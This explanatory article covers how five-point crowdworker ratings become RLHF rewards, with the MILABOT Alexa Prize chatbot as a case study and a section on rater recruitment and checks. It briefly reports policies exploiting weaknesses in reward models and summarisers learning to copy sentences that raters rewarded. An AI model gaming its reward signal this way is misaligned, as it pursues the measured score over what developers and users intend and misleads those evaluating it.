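# Crowdworker ratings on a five-point scale as reinforcement learning feedback for chatbots

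## How a rating becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on human judgements of its replies. Developers pay people, called raters, to judge replies, often on a five-point scale. They then adjust the chatbot so that it is more likely to give the kinds of replies the raters liked. Many raters are crowdworkers, whom developers reach through an online platform or a vendor's pool. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps for OpenAI's InstructGPT model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes the same sequence as standard.

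Developers need RLHF because a language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and good prediction does not guarantee that the model does what a user wants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch and points out that for many tasks, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula. For instance, nobody has a formula for a funny reply, though most people can read a joke and give an opinion of it. RLHF uses such opinions in place of a formula.

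### One reply, from prompt to reward

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The chatbot advises blotting the stain, covering it with salt and scrubbing it under hot water. Three raters separately score the reply 4, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

The project now has to combine the three ratings into one number. Their mean is 3.67 and their median is 4, so the choice between them changes the label. Real projects have more elaborate rules. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of replies, rated from 0 to 4, that the chip maker NVIDIA released. At least three raters scored each reply. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it, and the team kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. The jumper reply would not have needed extra raters under this rule.

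The developers then train a reward model on thousands of scored replies, including the jumper reply with its score of 3.67. A reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. It is usually a language model whose last layer, which picks the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a score. Early in training, it might give the jumper reply 2.9. A loss function, the formula that measures the error, turns the gap of 0.77 into a penalty, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce that penalty. After many rounds, the model might give the reply 3.5. The developers want the reward model because it can also score replies that no rater has read.

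The last step is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever scored higher, without being shown the right answer. The chatbot being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. It builds a reply one word or word-piece at a time, and in most set-ups, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain, it receives the reward only when the reply is complete.

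The policy receives the jumper question again and writes several new replies. Suppose the hot-water advice scores 3.5, a reply that recommends cold water and patience scores 4.2, and a curt "take it to a dry cleaner" scores 2.4. The average is about 3.4. In simplified form, training raises the probability of replies that score above the average and lowers the probability of the rest. The cold-water reply becomes much more likely, and the hot-water reply becomes slightly more likely because 3.5 is just above the average. The hot-water reply starts to become less likely only after cold-water replies are common enough to raise the average above 3.5. Developers also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from the original chatbot. Without one, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

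The reward also depends on the developers' choices. HelpSteer2's raters scored five qualities of each reply, and Wang and colleagues calculated the reward as 0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness plus 0.45 times coherence. They chose these weights without input from the raters, picking the ones that best separated good replies from bad ones on RewardBench, a public test for reward models.

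### Why raters do not score every reply

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes human ratings as "costly, slow, and inconsistent". In early work at OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected 5,000 human judgements for their simpler tasks and 60,000 for summarising text. Each training run then used two million replies. If three raters had each spent a minute on every reply, scoring one run would have taken 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years.

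A reward model is useful even in smaller runs because it scores replies immediately and as often as the developers like. The HelpSteer2 team's reinforcement learning took 64 steps with 128 replies in each, or roughly 8,000 replies, and its vendor had engaged about 1,000 raters. That many people could have scored the replies, but they would have had to finish each batch before the next could begin, and the team tried five learning rates and five penalty strengths before it settled on a final version. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000, with no human labels, for the reinforcement learning.

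The third complaint, inconsistency, is harder to fix this way. A trained reward model always gives the same reply the same score, but it learned to score from inconsistent raters. It also has to extrapolate, because raters see only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and replies. Chaudhari and colleagues note that many different reward models can fit the same labels perfectly, while nearly all of them are wrong about some prompts and replies outside those labels.

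### Two different things called a five-point rating

Each score for the jumper reply was an absolute rating, meaning the rater judged the reply on its own. Many projects use graded comparisons instead. They show the rater two replies, here the hot-water advice (A) and the cold-water advice (B), and offer five answers: A much better, A better, about the same, B better, or B much better. A rater who knows something about wool might choose "B better".

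Rating one reply and comparing two are easy to confuse because both produce a whole number from 1 to 5. Lambert presents both in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, and notes that the name "Likert" is also used for the comparison. A Likert-type item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a question whose possible answers are ordered, so both questions qualify. A "4" in a data file may therefore mean that a reply was good or that reply B beat reply A, and you can tell which only from the question the rater was shown.

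They do not record the same facts, as a few invented pairs show.

| The two replies | Absolute ratings | Graded comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both excellent | 5 and 5 | About the same |
| Both useless | 1 and 1 | About the same |
| Both good, B slightly better | 4 and 4 | B better |
| A poor, B good | 2 and 4 | B much better |

The first two rows show the main weakness of comparisons. A tie between two excellent replies produces the same label as a tie between two useless ones. The reward model loses this distinction too. It usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two replies' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first. Rewards of 5 and 5 give a probability of one half, and so do rewards of 1 and 1. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can only determine differences in reward. Adding the same amount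 to the rewards of all replies to a given prompt doesn't change the fit to the labels.

For choosing between replies to a single prompt this does no harm, since every candidate shifts by the same amount. Across prompts it does matter. With a reward model of this kind, Wang and colleagues observe, a reply that earns 4 on one prompt need not be better than a reply that earns 2 on another, and they think this makes training the chatbot harder. (They were arguing for a reward model trained on absolute ratings, their own.)

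Designers can let raters reject both replies. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered six degrees of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". They left out ties to keep raters from avoiding a choice. But they excluded the "neither" answers from the training data, so the reward model could not learn from them which pairs had no valid reply. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found that most designs had no "neither" option. They suspect that this omission causes the most trouble when raters judge whether a reply is harmful.

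Absolute ratings have the opposite problem, shown in the third row of the table. A five-point scale is coarse, so two replies of different quality often get the same score. HelpSteer2-Preference measures this directly, because the same raters scored each reply separately and then compared the two. The comparisons had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, and one would expect a high figure when people give both answers in one sitting. But among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the raters showed a consistent preference for one reply in 45.5% of cases. A training set of only absolute ratings would have recorded those pairs as equal.

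Comparisons may also be easier to give. Ziegler and colleagues report that people in early trials struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute number. A rater comparing two replies can judge each against the other, whereas a rater with one reply has only the guidelines. This advantage shrinks when the replies are bad in different ways. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training (2023)* cites earlier research in which people struggled to compare overall quality reliably when the texts mixed several kinds of fault. For example, it is not obvious how a rater should rank a friendly, thorough reply with one dangerous step against a safe reply that barely answers.

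Absolute ratings and comparisons overlap a little in practice. HelpSteer2's raters scored both replies to a prompt one after the other, because the team found that this gave better-calibrated scores, so its absolute ratings partly reflect comparison. Lambert says that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information. Ouyang and colleagues did this with InstructGPT, whose raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 but whose reward model learned from their rankings. Exceptions that trained on absolute ratings include HelpSteer2 and MILABOT, a 2017 chatbot with some 200,000 crowdworker ratings. Little is known about how the developers of the largest commercial chatbots use the two formats. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

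### Order and distance

Five-point ratings appear to be ordinal data, which have an order but no guarantee that neighbouring values are equally far apart. A 5 is better than a 4, and a 4 is better than a 3, but the two steps may differ in size because words like "good" and "excellent" don't specify the distance between them. Interval data, such as temperatures in degrees, have equal distances between neighbouring values.

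Averaging treats the steps between ratings as equal. The jumper reply scored 4, 3 and 4. Another reply with scores of 5, 5 and 1 has the same average, 3.67, so a reward model trained on averages receives the same target for a reply that everyone found decent and one that two people loved and a third thought worthless. The median, which uses only the order of the ratings, puts the second reply ahead, 5 to 4. But if a 1 means "dangerous", so that the bottom step is far larger than the others, the second reply should rank well below the first. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which ranking is right.

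Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 scores ordinal, but they train their reward model on the squared gap between predicted and actual score, which treats the steps between scores as equal. This practice is common and may do little harm if raters use the scale evenly. Graded comparisons have the same problem. HelpSteer2-Preference codes "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3, which makes "much better" exactly three times as strong as "slightly better", though no rater specified that ratio.

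### What a label is evidence of

The rater who gave the jumper reply a 3 may have spotted a real fault that the other two missed, since hot water and scrubbing can shrink wool. If so, the 3 is the best label of the three. But this rater may seldom give anything above a 3, in which case the score mostly reflects rater severity, a steady tendency to score low. Averaging the three ratings gives 3.67 in both cases.

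More raters would help with the second problem, because one person's harshness is an idiosyncratic error, and such errors tend to cancel out across many raters. The first problem may get worse. If most people do not know what hot water does to wool, ten more raters will mostly add more 4s, and the average will settle firmly on the wrong value. When most raters err in the same direction, a reward model cannot distinguish their shared bias from a well-supported standard.

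So it matters whose judgement the reward is meant to express. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward model as a stand-in for what the task's designer intends. Ouyang and colleagues, writing about a system they had built, were more guarded and said they had aligned it to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. The two descriptions agree only if the raters judge quality as the designers' instructions define it. Chaudhari and colleagues add that a reward averaged over many raters may match the preferences of none of them, just as no rater gave the jumper reply its average score of 3.67.

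The experiments of Ziegler and colleagues suggest that paid raters' judgments can differ widely from those of the researchers who design the task. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The raters matched the researchers' choice in 46% of cases on one summarising task and in 38% on a task about positive tone. The difference also affected the trained models. The summarising systems learned to copy whole sentences out of the article, and raters preferred the results even to summaries that people had written. The researchers offer two explanations. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is rarely inaccurate, so the raters may have been following an incomplete standard. Some raters may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check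 accuracy, in which case the policy learned from their shortcut.

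## A chatbot trained on 200,000 crowdworker ratings

MILABOT is an early example of a chatbot trained on absolute ratings and then tested on the public. A team at the University of Montreal built it for the Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon launched in 2016. Each team had to build a "socialbot" that could chat aloud about popular subjects such as films, sport and politics through Amazon's Echo speaker. Users could score each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes the whole process, so readers can follow the crowdworkers' ratings through training and compare the results with what users thought.

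MILABOT had 22 separate programs, called response models, that proposed candidate replies. Some filled in templates, some retrieved text that people had written online, and some were neural networks that generated text. The policy picked one of these candidates, whereas the policy in the jumper example composes replies word by word. When a user said "Yes, I have two rabbits", the candidates included "bye doggie", a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, and "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits." The policy picked the last one. Training the policy could improve how it chose among the candidates, but not the candidates themselves.

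### The rating task

The team hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater saw the last four utterances of a conversation between an Alexa user and an early version of the bot, along with four candidate replies, and scored each reply from 1 to 5. The team collected 199,678 of these scores. It drew about three quarters of the conversations at random, so common remarks came up repeatedly and more raters judged the replies to them.

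The researchers considered asking for separate ratings of qualities such as fluency and relevance, but settled on one overall score. Rating fluency seemed pointless because most candidate responses came from human-written text, and earlier research had found that raters seldom agree about relevance.

The scale shown to raters combined appropriateness and interest. A 1 meant that the reply was inappropriate and made no sense, a 3 meant "acceptable, but not interesting", and a 5 meant "highly appropriate and interesting". The lower half therefore mostly measures whether a reply fits, and the upper half whether it is interesting. Some replies have no obvious rating. When a user named Star Wars as a favourite film, for example, one candidate reply was the international dialling code for Antarctica, which is mildly interesting but irrelevant. The paper describes the scale as a measure of appropriateness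 and mentions interest only in the wording shown to raters, so it is hard to tell how much the designers meant interest to count.

### Correcting the labels by hand

The researchers read through the labels and found that raters often gave high scores to generic replies that would fit almost any conversation, such as "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" They accepted that such a reply can be fine once, but expected it to do harm if the bot kept repeating it.

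The researchers adjusted some of the ratings by rule. For four response models that produced mostly generic sentences, they lowered every 5 to a 4. They took one point off any reply made up entirely of stop-words, very common words such as "what" and "you". They also capped every score at 2 for a fifth response model, which answered questions about films, because it had a bug while the raters were working.

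Raters who gave generic replies high scores were partly wrong by the wording on the screen. If a 3 means acceptable but not interesting, a 5 for a stock phrase is hard to justify. But the researchers worried mainly about repetition, which the raters were not asked to judge. A rater who saw only four utterances could not know that the bot had used the same line ten turns earlier.

Most of the judgements in the corrected labels were therefore still the crowdworkers', but the researchers had crudely added their own view of what makes a good conversation. The first rule depended on which program had produced a reply, so a template program called Alicebot lost its 5s for good jokes as well as for stock phrases. A generic reply lowered from 5 to 4 still outranked an on-topic reply with a 3. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes the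 rating task without mentioning these changes, which anyone reusing such labels would want to know about.

### From five labels to one score

The team trained a neural network on 137,549 of the labels, used 23,298 to choose its settings and held back 38,831 for testing. The network takes in 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate reply, such as whether the reply shares a word with the user's last remark. One group of features identifies the response model that produced the reply, so the network could learn to give Alicebot's replies low scores without learning what makes a reply generic.

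The network then gives a probability to each of the five labels. Suppose it gives the "Hurrah!" reply a 10% chance of being very poor, 20% poor, 30% acceptable, 30% good and 10% excellent. The last layer multiplies these probabilities by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and adds the results:

0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.1

The simplest version of MILABOT gave the user whichever candidate response had the highest total. We call this the ratings-only policy because it learned only to predict crowdworkers' ratings.

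The network learned the five probabilities without assuming that the labels were equally far apart, or even that they had an order. Its penalty in training depended only on the probability it gave to the correct label, so when that label was 5, the penalty was the same whether the network put the remaining probability on 4 or on 1. Serban and colleagues assumed equal steps only afterwards, when they weighted the probabilities from 1 to 5 to produce a score. They set these weights by hand because they had no labels from which to learn them, and they said it was unclear whether the score was related to the scores of real Alexa users.

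On the held-back labels, the network's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.40. Its average squared error was 1.10, against 1.30 for a model that always guessed the average rating, so the network explained only about 15% of the variation. Some of the rest must come from disagreement among raters, which no network could have predicted. The held-back labels also seem to have included the hand corrections, in which case the 0.40 partly measures how well the network had learned the researchers' rules.

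The researchers then let the policy choose among candidates that crowdworkers had already rated. About 8% of its choices were rated excellent, more than double the share for any of the simpler methods they tried, but about 46% were rated poor or very poor. Its choices averaged 2.63, below "acceptable" but well above the 2.25 of a simple heuristic. The heuristic used an answer from Evi, Amazon's question-answering service, when there was one, and otherwise used Alicebot. The low scores were partly due to the candidates, since the policy could not choose a good reply when all of them were bad.

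### Good replies and good conversations

A policy that picks the best-rated reply at every turn may still produce a disappointing conversation. Serban and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to talk about politics. A political joke may please the user for one turn, but they then find that the bot cannot debate politics. A short news item is less fun at first but may lead to factual questions that the bot can handle. A crowdworker who rates only the next reply has no reason to prefer the news item.

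The team also had scores from Alexa users, which covered whole conversations. The researchers described choosing between the two kinds of score as a trade-off between bias and variance. A method has high variance if its results would change a lot with a different sample of data, and it is biased if it would miss its target even with unlimited data. Training on the crowdworkers' ratings had low variance, because there were nearly 200,000 ratings and each applied to a particular reply. But the researchers expected substantial bias, because ratings of single replies do not measure satisfaction with a conversation. Using more raters or more careful ones would not have removed this bias, because they would still have been rating single replies.

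Users' scores measured what the team wanted to improve, but they were hard to train on. There were only a few thousand of them, and a 2 for a long conversation doesn't show which reply spoiled it. Many scores also had little to do with the choice of replies. The speech recogniser misheard people, some users wanted to play games, and many seemed to be children or teenagers. Under the two best policies, conversations averaged 3.17 when the bot opened with a question about animals, food or films, and 2.91 when it opened with news or politics. Users could also leave without giving a score, and the researchers suspected that those who did were often dissatisfied.

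To see how much they could learn from users' scores, the team trained a reward model on 4,340 scored conversations. The model predicted the user's final score from 23 features, including the length of the conversation so far, the mood of the user's last remark and the rating network's five probabilities for the reply. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Its squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for a model that always guessed the average.

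So the crowdworkers' ratings of a reply, even combined with other information, did little to predict how a user would score the conversation. The researchers attributed this to the small amount of data and the many outside influences on the scores. That is plausible, but the correlation would also be low if raters and users valued different things. Papaioannou and colleagues (2017) also found users' scores difficult to use. In *Alana*, they describe a rival to MILABOT in the Alexa Prize, whose ranking of candidate replies they trained on user feedback that they call noisy and sparse.

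### Practising in a simulated conversation

The team wanted a policy that accounted for later turns but could still learn from the plentiful crowdworker ratings, so they trained it in a simulated conversation. The simulator records only three things about the user's last remark: its type (one of ten, such as a greeting, a request or a personal question), its mood (one of three), and whether it is generic. This gives 60 possible states. Each turn has five steps.

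1. The simulator picks at random a real recorded conversation whose last remark fits the current state.
2. The policy chooses one of the candidate replies.
3. The rating network estimates the probabilities of the five labels, and the simulator turns them into a reward. "Very poor" is worth -2, "poor" -1, "acceptable" 0, "good" 1 and "excellent" 2.
4. The simulator draws one of the five labels according to those probabilities. Other networks, which the team trained on about 500,000 recorded exchanges, use this label and the conversation to predict the state of the user's next remark. The label matters because a very poor reply often makes people say "What?"
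5. The simulator moves to the predicted state, and the next turn begins.

The "Hurrah!" reply would earn a reward of -0.2 - 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1, which is its earlier score of 3.1 minus 3. The reward therefore contains the same information as the ratings-only score, with zero moved to "acceptable", and it still assumes equal steps between labels.

The policy learned from these rewards through Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each possible choice. The value of a reply is its immediate reward plus a fraction of the value of the best choice on the next turn:

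value of a reply = reward now + γ × value of the best next reply

The fraction γ, called the discount factor, determines how much future rewards count. The team tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Even at 0.5, a reward three turns later counts for only an eighth as much as an immediate one, so the policy looked only a few turns ahead. The simulation was also rough, since its 60 states didn't record the topic. A simulated user could be discussing rabbits on one turn and an election on the next.

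For comparison, the team used the REINFORCE method to train another policy on the users' own scores. It divided each conversation's score equally among the bot's replies, but gave zero to any reply the user reacted to negatively. Training then raised the probability of replies with higher scores.

The researchers could not tell the policies apart by their scores on the held-back crowdworker ratings. The Q-learning policy averaged 2.64, the ratings-only policy 2.63 and the REINFORCE policy 2.61. But the policies behaved quite differently. The REINFORCE policy relied heavily on Alicebot's safe, generic replies. The Q-learning policy used Alicebot much less and more often chose facts, search results and comments from the *Washington Post*'s website, which had more content but could derail the conversation. Serban and colleagues suggest that it had learned in simulation how to recover when a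 risky reply failed. Ratings of single replies could not show whether people would enjoy a bot that took such risks.

### What the users thought

The team ran three live tests in the summer of 2017. The system assigned each Alexa user to a policy at random, and the team discarded scores from people who had already rated the bot. The first test compared six policies with about 200 users each. The second and third compared only the Q-learning and REINFORCE policies, with about 600 and 300 users per policy. (The 2017 paper gives conflicting numbers for the second test. The figure of 600 comes from the short version, and it fits the total of about 3,000 users that Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *The Bottleneck Simulator*, give for all three tests.)

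| Policy | 29 July to 6 August | 6 to 15 August | 15 to 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in simulation, rewards from crowdworker ratings | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| REINFORCE, users' scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| Simple heuristic | 2.86 ± 0.22 | not tested | not tested |
| REINFORCE, predicted users' scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
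| Ratings-only | 2.80 ± 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Ratings-only, adjusted to predicted users' scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 | not tested | not tested |

*Average user scores from 1 to 5, with 95% confidence intervals.*

Crowdworkers had rated the ratings-only policy 0.38 points above the heuristic, but Alexa users rated it 0.06 points below. With only about 200 users per policy, that small deficit could easily be chance, and the ratings-only policy might really have been somewhat better. But the intervals in the table imply that a lead of more than about 0.25 points is unlikely. The two scales measure different things, so the gaps need not match exactly. Still, the clear improvement in crowdworker ratings was not visible in user ratings, which is what we would expect if the researchers are right about bias.

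The Q-learning policy scored highest, at 3.15. This was above the 2.92 average for all teams in the competition's semi-finals but below the finalists' 3.31. Its rewards came from the same crowdworker ratings, which suggested that the ratings were useful after all, provided that the policy also learned to account for later turns in the conversation.

The evidence that Q-learning beat every other policy is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a significant difference, but they used a one-tailed test, which detects a difference in one direction only. On the published intervals, Q-learning's lead over the heuristic falls just short of the usual 5% threshold in a two-tailed test, even before any correction for comparing six policies.

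The ranking did not hold in the next two tests. The REINFORCE policy led the second, 3.06 to 2.92, and the Q-learning policy led the third by only 0.03. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the three tests are weighted by their approximate numbers of users, the Q-learning policy averages 3.00 and the REINFORCE policy 3.02, which is practically a tie.

Serban and colleagues offer several explanations for the reversal. The school year was starting, so fewer children may have been using the bot, and adults may have been less patient with a policy that took risks. More users had also tried rival socialbots by then and may have expected more. The researchers acknowledge that the tests may have been too small to tell which policy was better, and this seems the most likely explanation. The REINFORCE policy's average rose by 0.20 points between the first test and the second, although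 the team had made only minor changes to the rest of the system. That week-to-week shift is about half the gap between the worst and best policies in the first test, which scored 2.74 and 3.15.

It also makes one of the team's conclusions doubtful. The researchers say that both policies were substantially better than all the others, but in the first test the REINFORCE policy only tied with the heuristic. Its higher scores came in later tests that did not include the heuristic, and the researchers warn against comparing policies across tests.

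Both finalists learned mostly from crowdworkers' ratings, so their tie does not show how 200,000 of those ratings compare with a few thousand scores from users. The REINFORCE policy began as a copy of the ratings-only network, and the team then used the users' scores to adjust only a small part of it. *Conversational AI* (2018), an account of the science behind the competition, encourages readers to see the tie as a contest between the two sources of feedback, since it describes MILABOT as a system trained on conversation ratings. To measure the effect of the users' scores alone, the team would have needed a policy trained without any crowdworker ratings, and it did not test one.

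## Recruiting, instructing and checking the raters

The MILABOT team discovered what its raters had been rewarding only after it had collected the labels, and it then had to correct the labels by rule. Later projects put more work into choosing raters, instructing them and checking their work. This removes many bad labels and also gives project leaders several more chances to decide what counts as a good reply.

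### Who gets hired

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, which supplies raters to AI developers. Candidates first took a test in which they ranked replies, flagged sensitive text and wrote their own answers. The researchers had done the ranking and flagging themselves and favoured candidates whose labels matched theirs.

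The AI company Anthropic chose its raters by the quality of their writing and ignored their labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which raters wrote messages to a chatbot and labelled the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers invited US workers from Mechanical Turk who held its "Masters" qualification, read the conversations of the 20 or so most prolific, and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied ones. They later vetted Upwork freelancers in a similar way. They reasoned that people who write well probably judge well too, and that writing is easier to check than labels.

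The team also had crowdworkers review one another's conversations, and found little correlation between how well people reviewed and the quality of the conversations they wrote. The measure of reviewing was noisy, so this is only weak evidence against assuming that good writers are reliably good judges.

OpenAssistant, a public project from 2023, relied on more than 13,500 volunteers to write messages and rate replies for quality, creativity and humour. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that a chatbot trained on the OpenAssistant data did poorly at tasks such as summarising and extracting information. They suspected that volunteers had avoided these tasks because the prompts contain long reference texts.

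The HelpSteer team hired about 200 US contractors through Scale AI, tested their English, and trained them in a course that ended with a test on 35 sample replies. Only one rater scored each reply, a weakness that HelpSteer2 corrected.

| Project | Raters | How the project chose them |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Agreement with researchers' labels, and a writing test |
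| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 30 regulars and a wider pool of crowdworkers | Spot checks of their conversations |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Over 13,500 volunteers | Open to volunteers |
| HelpSteer, 2023 | About 200 US contractors | English test, course and 35-reply test |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | About 1,000 US contractors | Screening based on HelpSteer's |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Over 7,000 people in more than 80 countries | Degree, work experience or language, depending on the task |

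### Hiring people who agree with you

Ouyang and colleagues used a soft cut-off of about 75% agreement with their own labels. Such a cut-off can favour candidates who share the researchers' taste. Suppose the test has 100 pairs of replies, and in 20 of them the only real difference is that one reply is short and the other thorough. The researchers prefer short replies. Half the candidates do too, and half prefer thorough ones, but both groups match the researchers on 64 of the other 80 pairs. The candidates who prefer short replies score 84% and pass, while those who prefer thorough ones score 64% and fail.

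The candidates were evenly split between preferring short and long replies, but those who passed the test all prefer short ones. Their labels will agree with one another, which looks like a sign of quality, and a reward model trained on them will learn to score short replies higher. The test also removed careless candidates, as intended, but the score alone doesn't show who failed through carelessness and who failed for preferring long replies.

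Hiring this way makes sense if the reward is meant to reflect the designers' intentions, but it makes the labels poor evidence of what people in general prefer.

There is some evidence that the effect was small for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters without giving them the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the older models about as often as the screened raters did. But the same vendors supplied both groups, and people whose tastes differ on finer points can still agree that a much better chatbot is better.

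Training courses raise the same issue. A test on 35 sample replies needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key sets the standard.

### What the rater sees and does

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines used to collect graded comparisons along with absolute ratings. The rater follows these steps for each task.

1. Read the conversation and decide whether to skip it. Raters must flag and skip tasks that contain personal information, ask for unsafe content, or seek medical, legal or financial advice, among other things.
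2. Rate each of two replies from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes for particular faults, such as missing information.
3. Explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words.
4. Say which reply is better and by how much, with a reason of 10 to 50 words.

The first step limits which subjects the labels cover. If a chatbot trained on these labels later gives medical advice, its reward model will have to extrapolate from ratings of other subjects.

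HelpSteer2 used a similar screen with scores from 0 to 4. Raters also reported how confident they were about correctness, and were to choose "not confident" only when they couldn't verify a reply's key facts. Their answers could help distinguish a rater who knows what hot water does to wool from one who is guessing. But Wang and colleagues describe filtering the HelpSteer2 labels by agreement between raters, and don't mention using the confidence answers.

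Guidelines set the rating standard partly through worked examples, some of which settle questions of taste. One HelpSteer2 example asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. Raters are supposed to give the reply "No" the full 4 for helpfulness, even if they find it rude, and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" a 3. Similarly, the HelpSteer3 guidelines tell raters who consider two replies tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. Both rules are defensible and may counteract a liking for long answers.

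Examples can also leave the rule unclear. In one example from the original HelpSteer guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage, and a reply that only repeats the passage's first sentence scores 0 for helpfulness. Raters can't tell from this example whether the reply's main fault is the copying or the missing content. The distinction would have mattered to Ziegler and colleagues, whose raters rewarded copied sentences.

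Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe a looser approach, in which they largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. But their longer instructions told raters to check specific claims and never to reward made-up facts, and gave examples of terrible and great replies. Raters still often preferred replies with web links that did not work, even though opening a link takes seconds, so a written rule evidently doesn't guarantee that raters will apply it. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking.

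Instructions also change while a project is running. During the HelpSteer2 collection, the team and its vendor clarified several unclear cases, such as whether a reply's coherence depends on earlier turns. A coherence score from the first weeks may mean something different from the same score later. Agreement between raters improved during the project, though the team made other changes too.

### Time and money

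Careful rating is slow. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation and the two replies together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words, which take about four minutes to read. Written feedback in the related HelpSteer3 data averages 438 characters per reply, and typing that much for both replies, plus a sentence about the preference, takes about another four minutes. Each pair therefore takes roughly eight minutes, before any fact-checking or thought. With three raters for each of the 40,476 pairs, that comes to about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person, not counting the labels that the team discarded.

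How a project pays affects how carefully people work. Bai and colleagues tried to pay all their raters well above California's minimum wage, but Mechanical Turk workers earned money per task, while Upwork freelancers could earn it by the hour. The two groups had about the same number of regular raters, yet the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. They took on more work, and the researchers note that payment per task also encouraged quicker conversations. Hourly pay made it easier to encourage high-quality conversations.

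Companies that buy data from a vendor pay for a whole collection. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and says delivery typically takes six weeks, with a new batch each week. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because the instructions are still changing and the raters are still learning. They hope to see the chatbot improve by the fourth or fifth week. Some never see an improvement and must keep collecting comparisons of replies from a model they no longer trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model.

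### What the checks catch

The standard check is for researchers to label a small set of replies themselves, mix these into everyone's work, and see who gives the same labels. Bai and colleagues explain that these "golden" labels serve as the source of truth, so raters have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to match them.

Comparing ratings with the researchers' own golden labels catches people who click at random, and it can correct a shared mistake if the researchers know better. If they know that hot water shrinks wool and give the jumper reply a 2, raters who gave it a 4 will learn to look harder. But if the researchers, like most people, don't know this, the golden label will be 4 and a rater who notices the problem will fail the check, which gives anyone who wants to keep the job a reason to ignore such problems.

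Anthropic could not easily use golden labels, because every rater held a different conversation. When it had raters review each other's choices instead, people who often discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because their conversations produced replies that were harder to choose between. Dismissing raters for low agreement might have removed those doing the most demanding work.

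Some projects show a rater the same reply twice to measure intra-rater consistency. This quickly exposes random clicking, but a rater who wrongly believes that hot water is good for wool will pass by making the same mistake both times. A rater who remembers the earlier score will also pass.

Nobody reads 1,000 words in twenty seconds, so a very fast rating is suspicious. But a careless rater can get round a minimum time by leaving the page open, and an expert may rate a response quickly and correctly after spotting a fatal error in the first line. A maximum time discourages raters from looking things up.

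Written reasons help a reviewer check scores. If a rater gives a 2 "because the code deletes the user's files", the reviewer can easily verify that. But people can write a plausible reason for a score they chose on instinct, and some good judgements are hard to explain, such as why a joke isn't funny. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters should also avoid phrases like "I think that", which makes it harder to tell a complaint about facts from one about taste.

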